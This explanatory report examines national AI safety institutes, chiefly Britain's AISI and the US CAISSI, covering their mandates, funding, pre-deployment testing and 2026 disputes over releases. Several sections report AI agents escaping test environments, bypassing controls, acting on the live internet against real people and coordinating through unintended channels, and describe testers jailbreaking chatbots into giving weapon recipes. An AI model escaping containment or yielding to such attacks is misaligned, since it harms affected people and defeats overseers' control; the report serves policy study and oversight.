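# National AI safety institutes: their mandates, their access to information and what they should disclose

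## What the institutes are and what information they deal in

A national AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises the state on their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and about a dozen governments now run something similar, not always with "safety" in the name. Most are small technical offices with no power to give orders. But frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, give a few of them access to models, data or staff that the public never sees.

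People disagree about what a government should do with such a body. Some want it to keep testing and advising without regulating. Others would turn it into a security agency with first access to new models, give it legal powers to demand information, or leave the testing to private auditors who work to public standards. Each proposal depends on assumptions about what an institute can find out and who needs to know it.

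### Origins and changing names

The British body grew out of a taskforce on frontier models that the government set up in spring 2023. That year Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He later recalled that the pace of development surprised even them (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, The Star, 2026, first published in the New York Times). In November he announced the AI Safety Institute at an international summit at Bletchley Park. Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) write in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* that developers had previously briefed officials on the risks of their models, but at the summit the companies present committed themselves to independent testing of their latest ones. The government therefore needed people who could run the tests.

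The US government put its own AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes measurement standards and does not regulate. Other governments followed within months. In *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, sorted the early institutes by whether the government had created a new body or given the job to an existing one. Japan created a new body in February 2024, as Britain and the US had already done. Singapore designated its Digital Trust Centre, a university research centre that dates from 2022. The European Commission gave the role to its AI Office, which opened in 2024 mainly to enforce the EU's AI Act. In France, the computer science institute Inria and the metrology laboratory LNE started an evaluation centre in July 2024. Canada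 set aside C$50 million over five years for an institute.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, all of these governments, together with Australia, Germany, Italy and South Korea, signed a statement of intent to form an international network of institutes, which launched that November. South Korea opened an institute the same month. India had none when Mohanty and Bharadwaj argued for one in June 2024, but by May 2026 The Star listed India, Australia and China among the countries that had formed one. At the end of 2024, China's counterpart was a network rather than a single office. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) lists the Chinese AI Safety Network among the institutions that may play a similar role.

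Several of these bodies have since dropped "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and kept the abbreviation AISI. In January 2026, a speaker in the House of Lords complained that the change muddled two distinct concepts (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The international network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

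The American institute's mandate changed along with its name. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed the centre's focus areas as spreading AI through the US economy, winning acceptance for American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting US AI from adversaries. The official mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Britain's AI Security Institute has changed less than its new name suggests. Its research areas still include alignment (whether systems behave as people intend) and control (how people can oversee systems that don't), along with cyber misuse.

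### Functions, money and legal form

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, treated the British, American and Japanese institutes as one group. All three were technical institutions inside government, and none had regulatory powers. Their mandates covered the safety of advanced AI rather than AI policy in general. IAPS found that they shared the core functions of research, standards and cooperation, and that testing was central to their work.

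The institutes test models mostly through evaluations, in which staff give a model a set of tasks to learn what it can do and how it behaves. AISI, for instance, has had models attempt a 32-step attack on a corporate network that usually takes a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI finished it much faster. Researchers at the institutes also improve these tests and look for ways to fix the problems they find. AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, and has more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers.

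Standards turn the methods into guidance for others. NIST is taking public comments until February 2027 on a CAISSI draft about measuring "uplift", the extra help an AI system gives somebody attempting a task. Through cooperation, an institute passes knowledge between companies, its own government and its foreign counterparts. Britain agreed early on to run joint tests and exchange staff with the US, and to share computing resources with Canada, according to *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 essay on the OECD's AI policy site.

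IAPS also collected criticisms of the first institutes. Some analysts thought they were too specialised and neglected national competitiveness, or fairness and bias. Some thought they duplicated existing standards bodies, though this is less of a concern in the US, where the institute is part of the standards agency. A third criticism was that the institutes' closeness to industry might affect their impartiality. This is harder to dismiss, because an institute without legal powers sees only what companies agree to show it.

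The bodies differ more in their funding and legal status than in their work. In the table below, the British and American figures are from 2026, and the rest are CFG's figures from 2024.

| Body | Parent | Legal basis | Budget and staff | Power to compel companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Directorate of the ministry, with no statute of its own | £66 million a year; more than 100 technical staff | None |
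| US: CAISSI | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Centre within NIST, working through voluntary agreements | $10 million a year | None |
| EU: AI Office | European Commission | AI Act | €46.5 million to set up | Can request information and impose sanctions |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Unit of a public agency | Unclear in 2024 | None |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | Nanyang Technological University; media and technology regulator IMDA | Designation of an existing centre | S$50 million to set up, in 2022 | None |
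| France: AI evaluation centre | Inria and LNE | Programme of two public bodies | Unclear in 2024 | None |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Federal government | Federal budget of 2024 | C$50 million over five years | None |

The two leading institutes have very different budgets. The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that the American centre, which also lacked a permanent leader, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That roughly matches AISI's own figure of £66 million, or about $88 million at the exchange rate the New York Times used. The newspaper compared the American centre's annual $10 million with £360 million of British backing, which must be a total over several years. The funding gap is likely to grow, because HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced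 a further £120 million for AISI in October.

Money matters mainly because it pays for staff and computing power. AISI has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. It pays staff below the senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, which is high for a government office, but many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there.

The AI Security Institute has a weak legal footing. In October 2026 it described itself as a directorate of the science ministry, although by September the minister for AI was working from the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, judging by the address on a select committee letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). A directorate is part of a ministry and has no separate legal existence, so ministers can move, shrink or rename it without asking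 Parliament to change the law. The institute also has no claim on AI companies, which cooperate voluntarily. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a group of MPs, warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release or the disclosure of incidents. Nor does it guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

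### Misuse, accident and loss of control

The harms that institutes look for fall into three types, by cause. Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI system. In May 2026 four AISI experts asked a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. It refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a list of materials and equipment and a step-by-step recipe. This was a test, but someone who did the same and then followed the recipe would be misusing the system.

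An accident is unintended harm from an AI system that people can still stop. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks largely on their own) escaped the limits of a test. Anthropic and AISI reported their own incidents that summer. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament that agents in these cases had bypassed technical controls and reached real-world systems they were not supposed to reach. One had exploited an unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment. People could still intervene, and AISI stopped all the relevant activity once it had detected its own incident.

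Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct or stop an AI system. In the usual example, which is still hypothetical, a system designs its own successors without human involvement, and each generation is harder to check than the last, until nobody can reverse the process. On 29 November 2026, AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", a judgement it called highly uncertain. Burnham read the passage to a parliamentary committee the next day (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). AISI also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

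The difference between an accident and loss of control is one of degree. In one of the summer's incidents, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through channels nobody had meant them to have. That was an accident, because people could shut down the environment it happened in. The same conduct would be closer to loss of control if the system could copy itself elsewhere and evade containment, and AISI tests models for both abilities.

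An institute's mandate determines which of these harms it looks for. NIST directs CAISI towards "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which are mostly risks of misuse. That mandate gives CAISI little reason to ask how a company supervises the AI agents it uses internally. The mandate may be widening in practice, since CAISI has also published practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. AISI's research covers all three kinds of harm.

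### Kinds of information and the decisions they could change

Policy-relevant information is information about AI that could change what a government decides to do. It covers the capabilities of models, their safeguards, incidents, the security of model weights, internal deployment and the automation of AI research. It excludes much of what developers know, such as most details of how they build and price their products. Each kind of policy-relevant information is held by different people and affects different choices.

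The developer is the first to learn what a new model can do. An institute that tests the model before release, known as pre-deployment testing, learns next, before everyone else. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and withheld it from the public, AISI was the only government body outside the US with access to test it, and it released findings six days later. Governments also hold some of the information needed for testing. Some tests related to national security use sensitive information that only authorised public bodies may handle, so a company cannot run them alone.

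Capability findings mostly help a state decide which threats to build defences against, and how quickly. In a statement setting out spending on cyber defence and biosecurity, Narayan cited AISI's finding that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. AISI has also found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a government that learns of a dangerous hacking ability in a closed model has around half a year before it must assume anyone can have it.

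Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help or acting dangerously. Developers design them, but the people who attack them hardest know most about how well they work. AISI's staff have found major gaps in every leading model they have tested, and needed about six hours to get OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips. They pass the results to the company, which tries to fix the problem.

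In a June 2026 exchange reported in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a member of the House of Lords said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, and that the company had launched them anyway. The minister replying confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch. The peer wanted AISI to have a statutory power to delay a launch. AISI lacks that power, so the finding could inform Anthropic's decision about whether to release the models, but not a government decision.

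Whoever was running a system when it went wrong holds the information about the incident. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each reported some of the summer 2026 incidents themselves, and the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee list the lack of mandatory reporting as one of ten gaps in British arrangements. The details of an incident can matter more than the fact that it happened. According to Narayan, some of the test environments were misconfigured and some of the tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. Some models had been told that they were in a simulation, and continued to operate on that assumption after they had reached the real internet. He judged that existing security practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. If he is right, a government can clarify and extend its existing cyber-security rules, an option he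 proposed considering. If the agents had instead beaten well-built defences, the case for new rules on containment would be much stronger. An outsider can't determine which happened without the developer's own records.

Model weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model and remove its safeguards. The developer knows who inside the company has access to the weights and which intrusions its staff have detected. Intelligence agencies may know who is trying to steal them. A government needs both kinds of information to decide whether to impose security requirements on developers or have its own agencies help defend them. Limits on who may use a model also depend on this security, because they achieve little once a thief has the weights. The same is true once a developer publishes the weights, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade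 Committee worries about open-weight models because they are difficult to control after release.

The institutes receive far less information about internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without release. AISI says its access extends to companies' development approaches, while the New York Times reported in May 2026 that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained and created. Both accounts may be accurate if companies share some of their methods and withhold others, but either way the companies choose what to share. Information about internal deployment matters for deciding where regulation should begin. According to Narayan, all of the summer's incidents arose in testing or development environments, so a law that applied only to released products would not have covered any of them.

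Only developers can directly measure the automation of AI research, meaning how much they use AI to build the next AI and how much that speeds up their work. Outsiders get only part of this information. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, told Burnham at the hearing that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's recent publication. In its letter to Burnham, AISI wrote that companies were now using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development, though how far the process would go was highly uncertain.

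The government acted within a day. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) records a new Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and four "guardrails" that he wanted other countries to agree to during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The letter was only one cause. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and he told the committee that people in the industry had said intervention was needed. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday before the hearing, to press them on what they were seeing in their research.

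## The case for testing and advising without regulating

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) is a good example of what AISI was meant to do. Its two directors told the prime minister what they thought was happening. According to The Straits Times, they said the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. They can't give companies orders, and it was up to Burnham to decide how to respond.

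When the UK government set up the AI Safety Institute, it said in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) that the institute would not be a regulator, would take no responsibility for release decisions and would not declare any system safe. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI by testing models, doing research that companies and universities were neglecting, and passing information between developers, officials and other countries.

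Ministers kept to this position for most of the next three years. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Narayan gave much the same answer in April 2026, in a written reply recorded by Parallel Parliament, and said AISI's role was to build an evidence base for government decisions.

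### Why an institute might do better without powers

The main argument for an advisory body is that developers will share more with people who can't punish them. A company that shows a regulator a flaw in its product may be handing over evidence for a fine, whereas AISI helps the company fix the flaw for free.

The case for testing and advising without regulating also applies to information that companies find hard to share with each other. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology noted in 2023 that competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what firms can tell one another, and suggested AISI as a trusted go-between. If AISI staff found an attack on one developer's safeguards that might also work on a rival's, they could warn the rival without revealing the first company's secrets.

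AISI's access so far supports the argument. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026), AISI has access agreements with the major frontier developers and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. It did this without a statute, so voluntary access clearly works to some extent. It is harder to say whether a legal requirement would work less well, because Britain hasn't tried one. Developers also have their own reasons to cooperate. Government weapons experts know things that companies can't learn elsewhere, and companies would rather AISI found a dangerous flaw before a criminal did.

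Britain may also have little choice but to test and advise without regulating. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that firms based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Parliament could set conditions for offering a model in Britain, but a developer that disliked them could launch elsewhere first. British testers would then see the model later than they do now.

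Another argument is that an institute can recruit technical staff more easily if it doesn't regulate. AISI says its structure lets it "operate like a startup" inside government. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), written by its director, says the team included people from around the world with direct experience of frontier AI. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) also counts recruitment among AISI's successes, even though it pays less than the private sector. But this is mostly an argument for putting scientists in government and paying them properly. A regulator with the same freedom over pay could hire the same people, although casework and dealing with lawyers would probably put off some researchers.

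The argument about speed is stronger. AISI can change its tests at any time, while a regulator usually has to consult before changing a legal requirement. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every five months, it would grow nearly 28-fold in the two years Parliament might take to pass a law built around a particular test. The most recent models were already ahead of that trend in May. Parliament could avoid some of this problem by putting only general duties in the law and leaving the tests to an expert body. Someone would still have to decide what counts as passing, and the science may not be ready for that. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes safety standards as still nascent, and reports disagreement about whether to create a regulator for frontier AI soon or wait for a later bill.

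Finally, a body that doesn't certify models can't give false assurance that they are safe. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the model lacks it. If AISI approved a model that later helped somebody make a weapon, the developer could cite the approval in its defence, and the public would have less reason to trust the next approval. In 2023 the department accepted that evaluations might not reveal the full extent of a model's capabilities or prove that its safeguards work, and called them an early warning system.

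In practice, the line between testing and approving is less clear. The UK government, in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, promised to make sure that developers were "not marking their own homework". People who hear that, and then hear that AISI has tested a model, may reasonably assume that the model passed. AISI can avoid responsibility for release decisions, but it will find it harder to prevent that assumption.

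### A pre-deployment test, step by step

A test starts when a developer agrees to let AISI examine its models. No law requires this agreement, so either side can withdraw. At this stage the developer has nearly all the power. Ministers can encourage it to sign and can complain publicly if it refuses.

The developer then chooses which version of the model to share, how long before launch to share it, and how much of the protection around it to remove. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that its staff test for cyber misuse under deliberately permissive conditions, with some safety filters disabled and access to the open internet. They do this to learn what the model can do, which they can't see when a filter blocks the request. If those filters run on the developer's own servers, only the developer can turn them off. Other governments can also obstruct access at this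 point, as the White House did for 17 days in autumn 2026.

AISI has more control over the design of the test than over any other part of the process. Its staff choose which dangerous abilities to look for and build tasks that would reveal them, such as the 32-step attack on a corporate network. For biological and chemical weapons, they can draw on sensitive knowledge held by other parts of government. The developer can't make the test easier, although AISI's staff can only design tests that are possible with the access they have.

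Testers repeat each task because an AI agent may act differently each time. In July 2026 AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times across several models. In ten of those runs (about 8%), an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. If every run had carried the same risk, a tester who stopped after ten would have had about a 42% chance of seeing no such action. The security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving AISI's research systems and contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. AISI can shut down its own tests on its own authority.

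AISI then reports its findings to the developer, the only party that can change the model or its safeguards. The developer can fix the problem, restrict who may use the model, delay the launch or go ahead as planned. AISI can recommend any of these options but cannot require the developer to take it.

AISI also reports to the government. In 2023 the department planned for AISI to work with its Central AI Risk Function, a team that tracks AI risks for ministers, and to share results with other countries where it was safe. Ministers can use a finding to pay for better cyber defences, warn hospitals and banks, or propose a law, but not to stop the launch.

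### What AISI has achieved

The annual report gives figures for AISI's size and activity: the 30 models, the 100 staff and £240 million of continued funding from the department's research budget. These figures don't show whether anybody is safer. The report also calls AISI the world's leading government capability in AI safety and security research, which may well be true, but the department is describing its own institute. The department places AISI's work under an outcome called "technology you can trust", whose only indicator is the share of adults who have recently come across potentially harmful content online. That share could stay the same however well or badly AISI does its job.

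The number of vulnerabilities found is a better measure. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the annual report, credit AISI with finding dozens by testing models before release. Comparing this with other safety work would be easier if we knew how many were serious and how many the developers fixed.

AISI has also produced measurements that officials can use. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covered what leading models could do in cyber security, chemistry and biology. More recently, AISI reported that open-weight models trailed the leading models on cyber tasks by less than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025, which leaves governments less time to prepare.

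Inspect, AISI's testing software, may be its most widely used product. A tester writes an evaluation in three parts: a set of tasks, a procedure for attempting them, and a method of scoring the answers. The procedure can be a single question, or can give the model tools and let it work for hours. Inspect runs the evaluation on whichever model the tester chooses and logs each step. Somebody in another country can then run the same evaluation on a different model and compare the results, or read the log to find out why a model failed.

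According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes use Inspect, as do independent evaluators, including some in the US. They think it could become the standard tool for companies and public bodies, which would make it cheaper to start a testing firm. This would need steady government funding, but no legal powers. People use Inspect because it is free and saves them work, and they might be more wary of software from a body that could fine them.

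AISI's research on alignment and control is harder to judge. It runs its own studies, gives grants to outsiders and has signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind. The letter to Burnham shows that AISI thinks these problems are far from solved. A small institute could hardly have solved them in three years, and the companies, with far more money, haven't either.

### Findings that bind nobody

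The main objection to the advisory model is that a developer can ignore what AISI finds. Supporters reply that developers do act on its findings. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of changes they had made to their safeguards after AISI and its American counterpart tested them. Anthropic wrote that one attack had led it to restructure its safeguards rather than just block that attack.

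These examples show that advice can work when both sides want the same thing. OpenAI doesn't want its chatbot to give out recipes for anthrax, so it will usually be glad to learn how somebody could get one. It is less clear what happens when acting on a finding would delay a launch. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos after AISI had reportedly found ways around their safeguards, which suggests that a company may go ahead anyway. It is hard to say whether the launch was reckless without knowing how serious the flaws were or whether Anthropic fixed some of them first, but Anthropic alone made the decision.

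A supporter might answer that this is the government's problem rather than AISI's. Scientists should report what they find, and elected politicians should decide which risks the country accepts. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agrees that these decisions must ultimately rest with the government, accountable to Parliament. But this division of labour only works if the government can act on its decisions, and the committee lists the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment as one of its ten gaps. Regulating only at the point of use doesn't help much here, because a model still being tested isn't in use yet.

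Parliament could close this gap without turning AISI into a regulator. The Tony Blair Institute mentions the option of giving ministers interim powers while a longer-term system is worked out. AISI would go on testing and advising, and a minister would decide whether to block a release. However, this would weaken the main argument for the advisory model, because a company that knew a minister could use AISI's findings against it would have some of the same reasons to withhold information that it has with a regulator. The model's supporters have to accept either that nobody in government can act on a finding before a launch, or that developers may become less open.

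Ministers have begun to keep more options open. Narayan (2026) told the committee's chair in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". That may give AISI's advice more weight, since a developer that ignores it too often makes a law more likely. But Burnham's response to the November letter shows how slow the political route can be. He is seeking G20 agreement on his guardrails, though he admitted that the world couldn't wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027 to act.

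### From safety to security

AISI's freedom to change direction also lets ministers change the institute. Peter Kyle, then science secretary, announced its new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that "Security" better reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

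A ministerial statement of the same day, recorded by Parallel Parliament (2025), said that AISI's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination, which the department was dealing with elsewhere. The statement presented the team's priorities as unchanged, which isn't quite right. The 2023 plan listed societal impacts, including biased outputs and systemic discrimination, as one of four areas for early testing, alongside misuse, safeguards and loss of control.

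AISI continued to study other societal questions after the change. In May, techUK (2025), a trade body for technology companies, reported that AISI was still investigating whether AI could cause widespread disruption to society or manipulate people's opinions. AISI has since published large experiments in the journal *Science* on how chatbots persuade people. Its interest in fraud and child abuse also goes beyond national security in the usual sense.

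AISI, then, mainly gave up work on bias and discrimination. This is defensible, since hackers and weapons experts have no special skill in judging whether a recruitment tool is fair, and equality and data protection regulators already exist. But the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) warned of serious risks to equality and found that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI, so people may suffer harm and get no redress.

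Loss of control stayed in the remit, even though all of Kyle's examples were forms of misuse. Keeping AI under human control was part of the research agenda that techUK described three months after the renaming, and it was the main subject of the letter to Burnham. But no statute protects this work, so a future minister could drop it without a vote in Parliament, as Kyle dropped bias.

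## The case for a security agency with first access

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in 2025 but left it in a civilian ministry. The United States went further in June 2026, when President Trump put an intelligence agency in charge of deciding which AI models need special handling. The rationale is that a model able to break into computer networks is a national security matter, so intelligence and cyber agencies should examine it in secret before anyone outside the developer can use it.

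### What intelligence agencies can offer

Anthropic supplied some of the best evidence for this view in April 2026, when it reported that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. An attacker with the same list would have thousands of ways to break in. In a letter published by Representative Latta's office, lawmakers noted that some of the flaws had survived years of human review, and asked how the government could help software makers check, rank and fix so many at once.

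An intelligence agency can judge such findings better than a civilian tester. The tester might find that a model can exploit a flaw in a water company's software. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the US government's most sensitive networks, may know that a foreign government is trying to get into that company's systems. The NSA would then know to deal with that flaw first. It can't share much of this knowledge with people who lack security clearances.

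Security agencies are also used to guarding things that foreign spies want to steal. They have networks with no connection to the internet, which would make it hard for a thief to copy a model's weights or for an AI agent to get out. An isolated network would probably have prevented AISI's July 2026 incident, although the testers would have learned less about how the agents behave online.

Finding a flaw early only helps if somebody fixes it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can order civilian federal agencies to secure their systems, which no safety institute can do, and early access to a model gives it more time to act. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, officials wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats from GPT-5.6 before hostile governments could use it. Since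 open-weight models soon catch up with closed ones at hacking, even one extra month could help defenders a lot.

The same reasoning supports keeping the tests secret. A published test would show attackers which kinds of intrusion worry the government most, and a developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could train its model to do badly on it.

### The order of 2 June 2026

The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June, gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models have crossed it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and defence officials. The agencies share their assessments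 with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warns that a developer may therefore not know in advance whether its model will count.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under terms that protect its trade secrets. It can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so they can better secure critical infrastructure.

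The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, and the public may have to wait much longer. The order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the early access can last. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the government and a developer could keep a model from the public indefinitely. The order's wording allows this, although a company that has spent billions on a model will usually want to sell it widely.

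Under Section 3(c), none of this authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, secured the voluntary approach because he thought licensing would let the biggest companies capture their regulator. Trump probably had little choice because, as Just Security points out, he would have needed a statute to impose licensing, and the order doesn't cite one.

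An earlier draft of the order would have placed greater demands on developers. It allowed the government up to 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). It also had the agencies consult the director of NIST directly, whereas the signed order has them go through the Commerce Secretary. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Trump was due to sign the draft in May in front of the heads of five AI companies, but withdrew it hours beforehand after a few phone calls.

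The order never mentions CAISI. NIST, its parent, has a role in designing the tests and the framework, but the NSA's director doesn't have to consult the Commerce Department about a particular model.

### The August framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time, but wouldn't reveal its contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies only the benchmarking process, so the White House chose to keep the framework private.

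Officials went through the framework with invited companies the next day, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from people briefed on those meetings. They told Axios, for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either phrase. It leaves out open models and states that it doesn't restrict them after release. During the 30-day review, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

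### Anthropic and OpenAI in June

By August, officials had already shown how much influence they had without a framework. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and gave a small group of cyber defenders Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

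On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic would now need an export licence to give any foreigner access to either model, even inside the US, and would face penalties if it didn't comply. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and some of its own staff were foreign. It switched off both models for everybody that night.

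Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the grounds for the directive. It said that the US government, AISI and others had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. That makes the claim in the House of Lords that AISI had found ways around the safeguards less worrying, since a narrow jailbreak may give an attacker very little.

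Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's method had led Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that older and weaker models, including one from OpenAI, could do the same. It still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the old safeguards hardly justified an emergency ban. But outsiders have mostly Anthropic's account to go on, because Lutnick's letter, according to Anthropic, gave no details of the security concern.

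The Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls four days later. Lutnick's letter listed what Anthropic had agreed to in return. 9to5Mac reports that this included working with the government on protocols for future releases and reporting malicious activity. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its models and their safeguards, staff to help with the tests, and computing power. A supporter of the security view could fairly call this a success, since the government had better access after the dispute than before it.

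While Anthropic's models were still restricted, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said officials stepped in because the model's abilities were "Mythos-like". OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. But its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argues that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others.

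CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. The company then announced a public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A source described this as a green light from the administration, but a White House official rejected the description in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that decisions about releases rested entirely with the companies.

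### How voluntary is it?

Taken alone, the order is voluntary and sets no penalty for a developer that refuses to hand over a model. But section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 leaves departments with all the powers they already had by law, including export control. The Commerce Department could therefore demand a licence for Fable 5 ten days after Trump had disclaimed licensing, without contradicting his order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known use of export controls of its kind, so developers had no reason to expect it.

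Seeing what happened to Anthropic may also have influenced OpenAI's decision. Anthropic turned down a request and lost its two best models. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI received its own request and agreed. It may well have agreed anyway, as it had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline.

Companies also have commercial reasons to take part. Those that stay out of the framework may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the risk of officials switching off its models could have interfered with the sale, as Bove (2026) observes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.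 Ropes & Gray expect that if most large developers take part, others will come under pressure to do the same.

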